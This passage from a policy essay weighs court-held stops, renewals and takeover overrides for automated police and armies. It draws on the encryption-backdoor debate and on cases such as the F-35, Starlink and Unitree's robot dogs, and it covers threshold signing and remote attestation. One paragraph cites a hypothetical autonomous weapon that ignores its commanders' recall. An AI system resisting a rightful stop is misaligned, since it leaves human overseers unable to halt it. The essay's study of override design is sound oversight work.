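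Zittrain conceded several other objections. Armies start tanks without ignition keys because soldiers lose keys in battle. People who hold a weapon can usually defeat its electronics eventually, although a lock that takes months to break may still be worth having. Governments that trust the switch might also export more weapons, which would leave everyone worse off if the switch proved easy to bypass. The nuclear locks similarly made it easier to station weapons near the front.

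Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles show how hard launch controls can be to engineer. The United States gave several hundred Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters in the 1980s and later offered $100,000 or more for each one returned, but recovered only a few dozen. Governments have since agreed to add launch controls to new models as the technology becomes available. But Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015) found no evidence that any missile had secure launch controls, and Fortune (2016) identified none a year later.

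The main obstacle is time. A Stinger's battery lasts 45 seconds once activated, and soldiers learn to fire within ten. A satellite-navigation receiver that has been off for months may need longer than that to determine whether it is in a permitted area. Entering a code in advance would solve this, but someone would have to deliver new codes to every unit and protect them from theft. Small Arms Survey expects this work to be harder than designing the lock.

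### The F-35 and its spare parts

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. Europeans began to ask whether Washington could also switch off the F-35, an American fighter that more than a dozen allies fly or have ordered. A spokesman for the German arms company Hensoldt told Bild that the kill switch was more than a rumour, but he gave no proof, and nobody else has publicly produced any. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no such switch. Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry said its air force could use the jets without anyone's consent.

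The denials did not address a larger problem. The F-35 relies on regularly updated data files to recognise enemy radars and missiles, and most customers get theirs from laboratories at an American airbase in Florida. Customers also depend on American maintenance software and a shared pool of spare parts. If the United States withheld this support, the jets could still take off the next morning, but they would gradually become less effective, and more of them would stay on the ground. Outsiders can only guess how long this would take.

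The supplier can slowly disable the aircraft by no longer sending spare parts. This works much like an authorization that expires unless renewed, although nobody designed it as an override. Britain depends on the United States in a milder way. Its submarines can fire their missiles without American help, but the missiles come from a stock shared with the US Navy and go back to Georgia for maintenance.

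### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has used Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, to communicate and to steer drones. In September 2022 Ukrainian naval drones set out to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Starlink did not work near the coast, and Musk refused a request to turn it on there because he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered the service switched off during the operation, then corrected himself, saying it had never been on there.

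In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious case. According to its sources, Musk ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022. Troops lost contact with each other, and an attempt to surround a Russian position failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

If Reuters is right, Musk, a businessman in another country, halted part of an army's operation without taking over any weapons. Even by his own account, he decided where a Ukrainian weapon could work. He needed no special mechanism, because a company that runs a communications network can normally choose where to provide service.

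Ukraine later benefited from the same power. Russian troops had obtained Starlink terminals through middlemen and were fitting some of them to drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government began blocking every terminal in Ukraine that was not on an approved list. Russian units lost their connections, but so did some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time, which was a false stop. Another false stop had occurred in July 2025, when a software failure at SpaceX cut off Starlink users worldwide, including troops along the whole front, for about two and a half hours.

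### Chips and robot dogs

Some American officials want similar control over the chips that run advanced AI, to keep them out of China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. As introduced, it did not require a kill switch, but it required the government to study further security mechanisms.

Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, rejected kill switches in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a switch outside the owner's control would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls them. Nvidia had a commercial reason to speak up, since China's internet regulator had just summoned it to explain alleged backdoors in a chip made for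 the Chinese market. In December 2025 the company said it had built software that could help verify the location of its chips, but it let customers decide whether to install it.

The Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, is a recent example of the hacking risk Reber warned about. In March 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, reported that it contained a remote-access service that Unitree had not disclosed to customers. The robot contacted the service automatically when it had an internet connection. Anyone with the service's management key could find connected robots, look through their cameras and steer them. The researchers counted nearly 2,000 robots that had connected at some point, including several at universities.

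Unitree called the service a security vulnerability, said hackers had obtained the key illegally, and shut off access. It had already stopped selling the Go1. The Go1 is a small robot for hobbyists and researchers, but in 2023 US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from what appeared to be one.

Unitree's service was a takeover, in the sense used for the patrol machines, and one key worked for every robot. Whether the company meant it for maintenance or for something worse, outsiders got the key, as the cryptographers would have predicted. The case is strong evidence against secret takeovers with a shared key, but weaker evidence against a publicly known stop, because Go1 owners had no reason to watch for misuse of a service they had never heard of.

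### What owners do when they suspect a switch

A denial that a weapon contains a hidden switch seldom settles the matter, because the buyer cannot easily check it. In 1995 a member of the House of Lords asked whether Britain's American-made Trident missiles would have coded locks, whether Britain alone would control them, and how it could verify this. The government replied only that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent", according to Hansard (1995). To prove that a complicated machine has no hidden switch, a buyer would have to inspect all its software and electronics, which manufacturers rarely allow.

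Some buyers look elsewhere. Portugal's defence minister said in March 2025 that American unpredictability counted against buying the F-35, and Canada ordered a review of its purchase. In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from using Nvidia's chip despite the company's denials, though they also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. But good alternatives are scarce. The chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee said he regretted Denmark's choice of the F-35, but in October Denmark announced that it would buy 16 more. Ukraine kept using Starlink because nothing else worked at the same scale.

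An owner who stays with a supplier can try to become less dependent on it. Israel negotiated the right to fit its own electronics to its F-35s and to do much of the maintenance at home. Commanders can stockpile parts, or keep an older radio system in case the satellite link fails. The Pentagon objected to a supplier's influence over military technology in its 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

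The remaining option is to break the lock. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, making it accept software without the manufacturer's approval. He did not show that anyone had done so. Strategic Air Command had an easier job with Minuteman because it ran the missiles and could choose the lock settings itself. An interior minister who wanted to disable a court's stop would be in much the same position, since the ministry would employ the technicians who maintain the patrol machines.

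## Whether the argument carries over from reading messages to stopping machines

Much of the danger the cryptographers described comes from what the police asked for. In *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, the second edition of the 1997 paper on key escrow, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) argued that the demands for secrecy, coverage of every encryption product, and delivery of keys within about two hours greatly increased the risk. They also said that small key recovery systems are not difficult to build. A supreme court that wants to be able to halt one country's patrol machines makes only some of these demands.

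### How often, how fast and how openly

American judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025 and granted 1,242 extensions, according to U.S. Courts, or about eight approvals a day. By contrast, a supreme court with the power to stop automated armies and police might not need to use it for decades.

A key is much easier to protect if it is rarely used. Specter (2016), in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault, Exceptional Access, and False Equivalences*, wrote on behalf of the *Keys Under Doormats* group that repeated access to a private key drastically raises the chance of theft, loss or misuse. The court could therefore keep its key offline in a vault and split it among the judges, precautions that Neumann and colleagues thought too slow for exceptional access.

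But a stop may be as urgent as a wiretap. In Seoul, about two and a half hours passed between President Yoon's broadcast and the Assembly's vote, so a court with the power to stop the machines would have had little more time than the police wanted to allow for retrieving a key in the 1990s. Still, five judges can rush to a vault for a stop needed one night in ten years, which no group of officials could do eight times a day for wiretaps. Renewal is easier still, because the judges know the date in advance.

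Rare use also makes faults harder to notice. Police soon find out if a wiretap isn't working, but nobody would know a stop was broken until they tried to use it. The court would have to test it on real machines from time to time, and each test would take some automated police off the street and bring the key out of the vault.

A wiretap must also be secret, or the suspect will stop talking. Abelson and colleagues point out that this secrecy removes the first defence against misuse, the vigilance of the key's owner. But nobody could hide a false stop, because if 20,000 patrol machines stood still, the minister's staff would be looking for the cause within minutes.

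This openness helps only once someone uses the key. A thief who had copied it could wait, and the Juniper and Salt Typhoon cases show that intruders can go unnoticed for months or years. Cryptographers have already rejected one scheme that made access visible, in which Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed that unlocking a phone for the police would also make it permanently unusable. Schneier (2018), in *Ray Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor*, replied that nobody could secure the database of keys and that nobody knew how to build the secure chip the scheme required. The first objection is weaker against a stop, since the court needs one key and no database, but the second still applies, because a stop also needs hardware that resists tampering by whoever has the machine.

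### One fleet instead of every phone

Apple sells iPhones in more than a hundred countries. Specter argues that these countries distrust each other too much to manage access together, so Apple would have to keep the signing keys itself and use them for every police force that asked. It would also need a large legal office, for example to check that a phone Uzbekistan wanted to open was really in Uzbekistan. By contrast, one country's patrol machines come under one legal system and are made by perhaps a handful of manufacturers.

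Schneier (2008) drew a similar distinction in *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch*. He attacked a Microsoft patent application for a system that could send orders to other people's devices, for example to silence phones in a concert hall. He thought it would be very hard to decide who had authority over so many kinds of device, and to enforce those decisions. But he called the same task "comparatively easy" in closed systems such as aircraft electronics and military hardware.

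The simplicity of a stop also helps. Neumann and colleagues observe that simple requirements can have simple solutions, and give a door lock as an example. A signed message that can only mean "halt" is not much more complicated than a lock. A takeover is far more complicated because it has to work with everything the machines can do, and every new feature adds another way for it to fail.

But a single theft does more damage when there is one fleet, because one stop message can halt every machine in the country, whereas a spy inside a phone company still has to choose whom to listen to. Exports could also bring back the problem of many governments. If a manufacturer sold patrol machines to thirty countries and kept a key that worked in all of them, a thief who stole that key could stop the machines in all thirty.

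### What a theft would expose

If someone steals an escrow key, every message it protects is permanently exposed, including messages from years earlier. Someone who steals the key to a stop can only halt machines from then on. The court can replace the stolen key, and the ministry can restart the machines.

People may die while the machines are stopped, for example if a patrol machine halts while holding back a crowd or answering a call about a break-in. The ministry would also need time to replace the court's public key in 20,000 machines, and until then the thief could halt them again. A thief who can stop machines therefore does harm for hours or days, while one who steals messages can use them against people for the rest of their lives. For most crimes, that makes stopping machines the less dangerous of the two, but a country at war could lose a great deal in a day.

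Overrides also depend on signatures, which the 1990s debate treated separately from encryption. Abelson and colleagues saw no justification for giving outsiders access to other people's signature keys, because anyone who stole them could impersonate their owners. They added that a person who loses a signature key can get a new one. An override can follow this advice by giving the court its own key instead of a copy of the minister's. The machines' logs would then record whose key halted them, and a theft from the court would expose only the court's key. Separate keys don't make a takeover much safer, though, because the machines would obey a thief just as they would the minister.

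The argument against encryption backdoors applies in full to robots that can be used to listen to people. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (Akalin and Giaretta, 2026) argues that the European Union's proposed rules on scanning messages could extend to robots that let people talk to each other, such as one that attends school on behalf of a sick child, and that any monitoring built into such robots would act as a backdoor that attackers could use. Stopping a machine doesn't require monitoring, because the court only has to send a message. But judges need to know what is happening before they halt a police force, and a legislature might be tempted to give them live video from the machines, which would bring all the problems of a wiretap.

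### When the owner is the suspect

In the encryption debate, security engineers want to protect the device's owner. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the customer shouldn't be driving. This is a good objection for an ordinary motorist, but a court's override of automated police is meant to stop the government that operates them, so it would be useless if the interior minister could switch it off.

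The minister could probably get around a court-controlled stop, because the ministry owns the machines, employs the technicians and signs the contracts with the manufacturer. It could replace the court's public key, install software that ignores the stop, or cut the wire between the receiver and the motor. It could also buy a new model without a stop. In 2008 Schneier asked of Microsoft's idea, "Can they override my override?", and a court would have to keep asking the same question about the government.

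A minister who disables the stop on an automated army or police force defeats it completely. Encryption has no close equivalent, because a criminal who switches to an app without an access mechanism protects only his own conversations, and the police can still read everyone else's.

The owner's vigilance, which Abelson and colleagues valued, therefore both protects an override and works against it. The ministry has strong reason to keep foreign spies away from the court's key, and the same reason to keep the judges from using it.

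This problem arises only when the switch restrains the state itself. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes an American proposal under which the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to throttle or shut down AI models that cost $100 million or more to train. Companies could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The government would be enforcing that switch against companies, whereas with automated police it would have to leave in place a switch that works against itself.

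### What each attacker could do

Different attackers, including the ruler, want different things from an override. The table shows the most useful thing each attacker could do with each kind of override.

| Attacker | Stop | Order veto | Renewal | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Halt the force just before an invasion | Block a planned counter-attack | Jam the renewals until the force halts | Turn the force against its own country |
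| Criminal | Demand a ransom to leave the police running | Block a planned raid | Threaten the judges before the renewal date | Use police machines to rob or kidnap |
| Insider, such as a court clerk | Halt the force for a bribe or a grudge | Block an operation, or warn its targets | Delay the renewal, or sell the key to the ruler | Give orders, or sell the power to do so |
| Ruler | Disable the stop, or block its signal | Split a large operation into small orders | Force the judges to renew, or change the software | Seize the key so that nobody else can use it |
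| Key holder | Paralyse a government it dislikes | Obstruct lawful policing | Demand favours in return for consent | Seize power |

A foreign state that stole the stop key would probably save it for the day of an invasion. Suppose 10,000 machines guard a border, backed by a few hundred human soldiers. If the machines halt an hour before the attack, the invaders can drive past them. By the time the defenders have found the cause and replaced the key, the enemy may have destroyed or captured many of the machines. The stop itself kills nobody, but it leaves the country undefended at a moment the enemy has chosen. To take advantage of it, the enemy still needs an army, which most criminals and some hostile states don't have.

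A thief who stole an override that takes command of the machines would not need a separate army. In a country with 10,000 machines and a few hundred soldiers, the thief could order the machines to march on the capital, and only the soldiers would be left to fight them. The thief could also halt the machines by ordering them to stand still. A takeover is easier than a halt to use without attracting attention. Someone might order one machine to leave a gate unguarded or arrest one journalist, and the ministry might blame a fault or a careless officer.

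A stolen renewal key is less useful to an enemy, because it can only keep the machines running. It would be most useful to the ruler, who could use it to renew the court's consent without asking the judges. Without the key, the ruler would need the judges' cooperation or new software in every machine, since jamming the court's signal or arresting the judges would only make the consent lapse.

Insiders are a danger with every kind of override. Abelson and colleagues warned that greed, ideology or blackmail might lead trusted staff to abuse their access, and saw no reason to think the people running key recovery would behave better than others in sensitive jobs. Court clerks could abuse their access too, but so could the ministry's own technicians, who can reach the machines without the court's help.

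### Anyone who can update the machines can already command them

The strongest reply to the cryptographers is that those technicians, and anyone else who can sign the patrol machines' software updates, can already take over the machines. If a country has accepted that risk, a court override that can only halt the machines may add little danger.

Leif Ryge argued in a 2016 article, reproduced by MacSurfer, that nearly every update system for ordinary computers already has a "secure golden key". The Washington Post had asked technology companies to invent such a key for the police, and security experts had ridiculed the idea. Ryge's own computer ran the Debian operating system and trusted nine signing keys. Anyone who held one of those keys, and could get between the computer and its update servers, could install malicious software with full control of the machine. When the FBI asked Apple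 to help unlock the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, it was therefore asking the company to use a backdoor it already had.

Whoever controls the channel that carries a machine's orders may also be able to halt it. In 2011 the FBI seized control of Coreflood, a network of computers that criminals had infected with malicious software. According to Schneier in *Hijacking the Coreflood Botnet*, the plan was to replace the criminals' servers and send the infected machines a "stop" command. The FBI did not need a court-held key in each computer to do this.

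The reply is right that a court-held stop makes it easier for a thief to halt the machines but not to command them. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of getting the update key, and a separate 1% chance of getting the court's key. Adding the stop raises the yearly chance that a thief could halt the machines from 1% to about 2%. The chance that a thief could command them stays at 1%, because the court's key can't do that. If the court's key allowed a takeover, that chance would also rise to about 2%.

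Two past failures support the claim that a country with updatable police machines already runs a serious risk. Neumann and colleagues note that Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, relied on signing keys that belonged to legitimate companies. Fortune's *uh oh microsoft leaks golden keys to windows devices* (2016) reports that Microsoft accidentally published a way round Secure Boot, which controls what software a device will start. These failures also suggest that such a country should be slow to add another risk.

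The reply also assumes that an update is as quick and easy to misuse as a stop. Engineers can test a new version on fifty machines before sending it to the rest, or require a technician to install it by cable. A stop has to reach the whole force at once, so it can't have those delays. If the ministry takes these precautions with its updates, the court's stop may well be the easier target.

Supporters of location checks for exported chips defend them on similar grounds. CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, argues that the checks would not create a backdoor because they would use the secure channels that companies already use to manage their chips. The court could likewise send its stop through the channel that carries the minister's orders, which would avoid adding a second radio receiver for hackers to attack. But the group's argument also relies on the chip's owner controlling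 the software. A court's stop can't give the machines' owner that control, and the ministry could block the stop more easily on a channel it runs.

The *Keys Under Doormats* group had to answer a similar argument about Apple in 2016. Apple had described a vault for backing up users' passwords, protected by a specialised computer that permanently destroys the keys to a backup after ten wrong guesses. Matt Tait, a security researcher, argued that if Apple could protect such valuable secrets, the cryptographers could no longer say that nobody knew how to store an access key safely.

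Specter, writing for the group, replied that Apple's vault was secure because no third party had access. To let the police in, Apple would have to make the vault accept an extra signed message and keep a signing key that someone would have to use for every request. The group didn't dispute that engineers can store a valuable key, but said that storing one so that another party can use it repeatedly, without a high risk of catastrophic loss, is "impossible with today's technology".

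This answer works well against a mechanism that thousands of police officers use every year, but much less well against a stop that one court uses once in a generation. The court is another party, but it hardly ever needs the key. If a legislature let the court halt individual machines over everyday complaints, the key would be in use every week and the stop would lose this advantage.

Apple's vault also shows why the reply about updates both helps and hurts supporters of overrides. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, asked what would prevent Apple from reprogramming the vault to allow unlimited guesses. He called this probably the system's biggest weakness in Cryptography Engineering's *Is Apple's Cloud Key Vault a crypto backdoor?*, because a company that still has the signing keys could change the software. Apple addressed this by destroying those keys before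 the vault received any users' secrets.

An interior ministry that kept the update key could remove the court's stop in the same way. If it destroyed the key, as Apple did, nobody could remotely delete the stop or repair a dangerous flaw. That may be acceptable for a backup vault with one narrow job, but it is much harder to accept for 20,000 armed machines that need new software for years. A stop therefore adds less danger, but also gives less protection, the more completely the update key controls the machines.

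### A break-even sum

Whether an override is worth its danger depends on numbers that nobody knows, but a simple sum shows which of them matter most. An override pays if

c × s × L > m × H

where

- c is the chance in any year that someone tries to seize power with the machines
- s is the chance that the override stops the attempt
- L is the loss it averts if it does
- m is the chance in any year that someone misuses the override
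- H is the harm of one misuse

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a successful seizure of power does 100 points of harm (L = 100), c is 0.5%, or one attempt every 200 years on average, and s is 30%. The override then averts 0.005 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.15 points of harm a year. If a false stop of the police does 5 points of harm, the country breaks even when m is 0.15 ÷ 5 = 3%, or about one misuse every 33 years. A misused takeover might itself be a seizure of power, so H would be 100 and the break-even m would be 0.15%, or about one misuse every 667 years.

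The estimate of c matters a great deal. There were 200 or more successful coups between 1950 and 2010 across roughly 150 countries, a rate of a little over 2% per country per year. But many of those countries were unstable, and in a coup the soldiers usually act against the ruler, whereas an override is meant for the opposite case. An estimate of 0.5% might be too high for an old democracy with human police, and too low for any country where one person commands all the machines.

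The comparison between a stop and a takeover depends much less on these guesses, because c and L are the same for both. A takeover might be more effective, since a court could order the machines to protect parliament as well as to halt. But even if it defeated every attempt, it would avert only 0.5 points a year, and the tolerable chance of misuse would be 0.5%, a sixth of the figure for the stop. Thieves would also try harder to steal the takeover's key, because it is more valuable.

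Two changes to the calculation matter most. First, the ruler may disable the override before the attempt. If the chance of this is d, s falls to s × (1 − d). Second, the override may deter attempts. If it deters a share r of them, it averts harm of c × L × (r + (1 − r) × s), because a deterred attempt does no harm. The table uses d = 80% and r = 40%.

| Case | Tolerable yearly chance of misuse, stop | Tolerable yearly chance of misuse, takeover |
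|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 3% | 0.15% |
| Ruler disables the override before 80% of attempts | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Override deters 40% of attempts | 5.8% | 0.29% |

An override is unlikely to deter a ruler who knows he can disable it. If he disabled it only on the night of the coup, the country would have borne the risk of misuse for years without any benefit. The override can deter him only if he believes he can't remove it without somebody noticing.

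The machines themselves may also ignore a rightful stop, which would lower s further. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that ignores its commanders' recall because it has learned to "defend at all costs". A hard-coded switch would reduce this risk, but only if the technicians had left it connected.

The harm of a false stop is the figure most likely to differ between police and armies. A city without police for a day might suffer looting and some deaths, while an army that halts during an invasion could lose the country. If H for an army's stop is 50 instead of 5, the tolerable chance of misuse drops from 3% to 0.3%, so a stop worth having on police machines may not be worth having on army machines.

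The sum also compares only automated forces, with and without an override, when parliament may have the option of keeping human police. With the starting figures, attempts that the override fails to stop still lead to an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.7 × 100 = 0.35 points a year, before counting any misuse. If human police would keep the expected loss to 0.1 points, because so many of them might refuse to take part, the country would be better off keeping them. If parliament then replaced them because the machines had an override, the override would have made a seizure of power more likely.

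## Designs meant to confine an override to its rightful holders

Engineering partly determines how often someone misuses the override and how often the ruler disables it before it can be used, two of the unknowns in the break-even calculation. Cryptographers have worked for decades on preventing misuse, but less on stopping owners from disabling the protections on their own devices, because owners usually want those protections to work.

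### Splitting a key

The best-known threshold scheme comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three judges should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line y = 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The judges get the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 (from 13) and 5 (from 16). When the first two judges meet, they subtract 10 from 2 to find the slope. The result is −8, which counts as 3 in this arithmetic because −8 + 11 = 3. They then subtract 3 from the first judge's 10 to get the height at x = 0, which is the secret, 7. The second judge alone knows only that the height at x = 2 is 2. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits that point with exactly one slope, so one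 share reveals nothing about the secret.

If five of nine judges must agree, the computer uses a curve that takes five points to fix:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴

Here s is the secret, and the other four numbers are random. Real schemes replace 11 with a prime number nearly 80 digits long. Four judges working together learn nothing about the secret, however powerful their computers are.

The scheme is weakest when someone creates or uses the key. The computer that draws the curve holds the whole key, and so does the one on which five judges combine their shares. A thief who breaks into either computer can steal the key without the help of any judge. Clipper's split keys had the same weakness.

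Joint signing avoids this. In the small example, the key equals twice the first judge's share minus the second's, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. Suppose that signing an order means multiplying the key by 5, a number calculated from the order's text, and again taking the remainder. The first judge works out 2 × 10 × 5 = 100, which leaves 1. The second works out −2 × 5 = −10, which also leaves 1. Their results add up to 2, which is also the remainder from multiplying the key itself, 7 × 5 = 35. The judges have used the key without either of them computing it. Real schemes add random numbers to each judge's contribution so that an observer can't work out the share from it. The judges can also create the key jointly, so that no single computer ever holds it. Komlo and Goldberg published a widely used scheme of this kind, FROST, in 2020.

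A country could also give each of nine judges an ordinary key and program the machines to halt when they receive valid signatures from any five. The machines' logs would then show which judges had signed, whereas a FROST signature doesn't reveal this. But whenever a judge retired, the ministry would have to install a new public key in 20,000 machines, and it might delay doing so. With a shared key, the other judges can issue new shares without any change to the machines.

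### Nine holders and 20,000 machines

Suppose any five of nine holders can stop the patrol machines, and a thief has a 5% chance of compromising each holder in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of compromising at least five is

Σ C(9, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(9−i), for i from 5 to 9,

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from nine. The answer is about 3 in 100,000, compared with 5 in 100 for a single holder.

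A ruler who wants to prevent a stop has to silence holders rather than obtain their signatures. If a stop requires signatures from five of nine holders, detaining five leaves only four, which is too few. In general, when a stop requires k of n signatures, any k holders can cause a false stop, and silencing n − k + 1 holders blocks every stop. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of holders, each extra signature that a thief must obtain means one fewer person for the ruler to silence.

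The table also shows how often holders would be unavailable by accident, assuming each has a 10% chance of being out of reach when the override is needed.

| Signatures needed | Yearly chance that a thief gets enough holders | Holders the ruler must silence | Chance that too few are within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 0.8% | 7 | 0.0003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.000003% | 3 | 5% |

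Adding holders helps on both sides. With thirteen holders and seven signatures, the thief must compromise seven people and the ruler must silence seven.

The table's figure of 3 in 100,000 is a best case because it assumes that the holders would be compromised independently of one another. If all nine use the same model of signing device, and a thief has a 1% chance each year of finding a flaw that opens all of them, the chance of misuse is at least 1%, about 300 times the table's figure. Holders may also share a building, an IT department or a bodyguard service. Buying devices from several makers and spreading the holders across several cities would help, but nobody can measure how much.

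Thieves can also collect shares over many years. If each share has a 5% chance of being copied each year and nobody notices, the chance that the thieves have at least five after ten years is about 27%. In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung showed how holders can regularly replace their shares while keeping the same key. In the small example, the judges could add the line y = 4x to the old one. This changes every share but leaves the height at x = 0 unchanged, so the secret is still 7 and the old shares are useless in combination with the new ones. Replacing the shares every year would cut the ten-year risk to about 3 in 10,000, provided that the thieves lost access to each holder's computer before the next replacement.

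### Stop or renewal

A ruler can defeat a stop command by detaining the holders or jamming the radio, but if the machines need regular renewal to keep operating, those tactics only make a halt more certain. With nine holders, the ruler would have to obtain five signatures every month by force, fraud or persuasion.

More frequent renewals would cause more false stops. With the 10% figure from the table, too few holders would be within reach about once every 94 years if renewals were monthly, about once every 22 years if they were weekly, and about once every three years if they were daily. Letting holders sign as much as a week early would make these stops rarer.

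A monthly renewal would rarely fall due during a coup as short as President Yoon's, so a country could combine renewal with a stop and set a different threshold for each. If any five holders could stop the machines and any three could renew consent, accidental lapses would almost disappear, but the ruler would need to coerce only three people to renew consent.

Renewal also requires a clock that the ministry can't turn back. If the machines get the time from the ministry's servers, the ministry can keep last month's consent valid indefinitely by sending a false date. Each machine therefore needs its own protected clock, with a battery that lasts longer than the renewal interval.

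For armies, a sudden halt may be too dangerous. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, discuss a related case, in which a supplier withdraws an AI model that an army relies on. They accept that shutting down may be safer than carrying on, but call a system that always shuts down "strategically brittle" if it has no replacement. After a lapse, an army could let its machines hold their positions and return fire but prevent them from entering cities. An enemy who blocked the renewals would then gain less. But a ruler would keep some use of the machines, and could try to tamper with the maps they use to locate cities.

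### Smaller fleets, slower changes and public logs

Giving each part of the force its own key limits the damage from one theft. If ten regional panels each controlled 2,000 machines, a thief who defeated one panel could halt only those 2,000. But the ruler may need only one region's machines to seize the parliament. If he has an independent 10% chance of neutralising each panel, he has a 65% chance of neutralising at least one. A national panel that could halt every region would make his task harder, but it would again give thieves a single target.

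Delaying orders helps against theft, because honest holders who hear of a false order can cancel it before it takes effect. But a day's delay on a stop order would be useless against a fast coup. Delay works better on changes to the override itself. The machines could halt at once on a valid order but wait thirty days before accepting a new court key or a new table of permissions. The ministry would have to publish the change, giving journalists and members of parliament a month to object. Urgent repairs to the override would also have to wait.

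A halt could also expire. Five holders might be able to stop the machines for 48 hours, with seven needed to agree to any extension. A thief with five keys or a hostile court could then do only limited harm. But a ruler might wait out the 48 hours, so the holders would need a safe place to meet again and extend the halt.

Public logs make misuse easier to detect. Each entry includes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the previous entry. Altering an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone with an earlier copy of the log can notice. Websites have relied on this since 2013, when Google began Certificate Transparency, which puts the certificates that identify websites into public logs. A company can then find out if someone has obtained a false certificate in its name.

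A false stop is obvious even without a log, so logs are more useful for software updates, renewals and tests, which could otherwise go unnoticed. The machines could reject any update that lacked proof of an entry in the log. The operator might still show one log to the machines and another to the public, so independent observers must be able to compare copies.

### What the encryption designs prove

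Cryptographers who study exceptional access have also tried to make misuse visible, expensive or impossible. Several of their ideas are better suited to overrides than to wiretaps.

In *Secure Protocols for Accountable Warrant Execution* (2014), Kroll, Felten and Boneh described a system in which a phone company encrypts its records under many keys. Several independent authorities must cooperate to produce the key for any one record, and they do so only on a judge's signed order. An order for one suspect's records for March opens only those records, whereas a Clipper key opened every call a phone had made. The proof assumes that enough of the authorities are honest and that the company encrypted its records correctly. An override can be just as narrow if each court order names one action and one date.

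*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), by Frankle, Park, Shaar, Goldwasser and Weitzner, describes a system for court orders that must stay secret for a time. A judge posts a commitment, a number that fixes the text of an order without revealing it. Companies and investigators later post mathematical proofs that they acted within the order, and courts can jointly calculate totals without disclosing individual cases. This would suit a court's veto over a military operation, because the court could commit to its ruling at once and publish the text after the danger had passed. However, the system can't force anyone to post, so an agency that spies without an order and records nothing leaves no trace in it unless somebody else reports the spying.

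In *Crypto Crumple Zones* (2018), Wright and Varia weakened encryption by a chosen amount, so that a government could break it only by doing an enormous calculation. They estimated that they could impose a starting cost of $100 million to several billion dollars, plus $1,000 to $1 million for each message. There would be no stored key to steal, and mass surveillance would be unaffordable. But the design depends on nobody finding a much cheaper way to do the calculation, and it gives the same access to any rich state. A long calculation would also delay a stop during the hours that matter most. A better way to make a stop difficult to use would be, for example, to require judges to appear in person and sign their names in public.

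In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer set out to prevent secret misuse altogether. Their first design allows access only to messages encrypted after someone has activated a warrant, with evidence of the activation on a public ledger. They proved this design secure under fairly standard assumptions, including that nobody can forge the ledger. Opening older messages was much harder because it needed a form of encryption that unlocks when someone supplies a valid mathematical proof, and nobody had a practical version.

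This difference favours overrides, since a stop only has to affect what the machines do next, whereas an encryption backdoor may also have to unlock old messages. Even so, requiring proof of publication before an emergency halt would be unwise, because a ruler could block the ledger as well as the court. The requirement makes more sense for renewals and changes of key, which are less urgent.

All four designs protect the public from someone with special access, but only if the devices follow the rules. A ministry that runs its own software on the patrol machines can ignore the rules, so the court also needs some control over the hardware.

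### Sealed hardware and remote proof

Tamper-resistant hardware keeps keys and important software inside a chip or case that is hard to open without destroying its contents. It could hold the court's public key, the protected clock and the program that checks stop orders.

Such a chip can also prove to a distant court what software it is running, a process called remote attestation. When a patrol machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software. The court sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hash, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The court then compares the hash with that of the approved software. The random number prevents the ministry from replaying a genuine answer it recorded earlier.

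Apple has used this method since 2024 for the servers that process some of its customers' AI requests. An iPhone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log.

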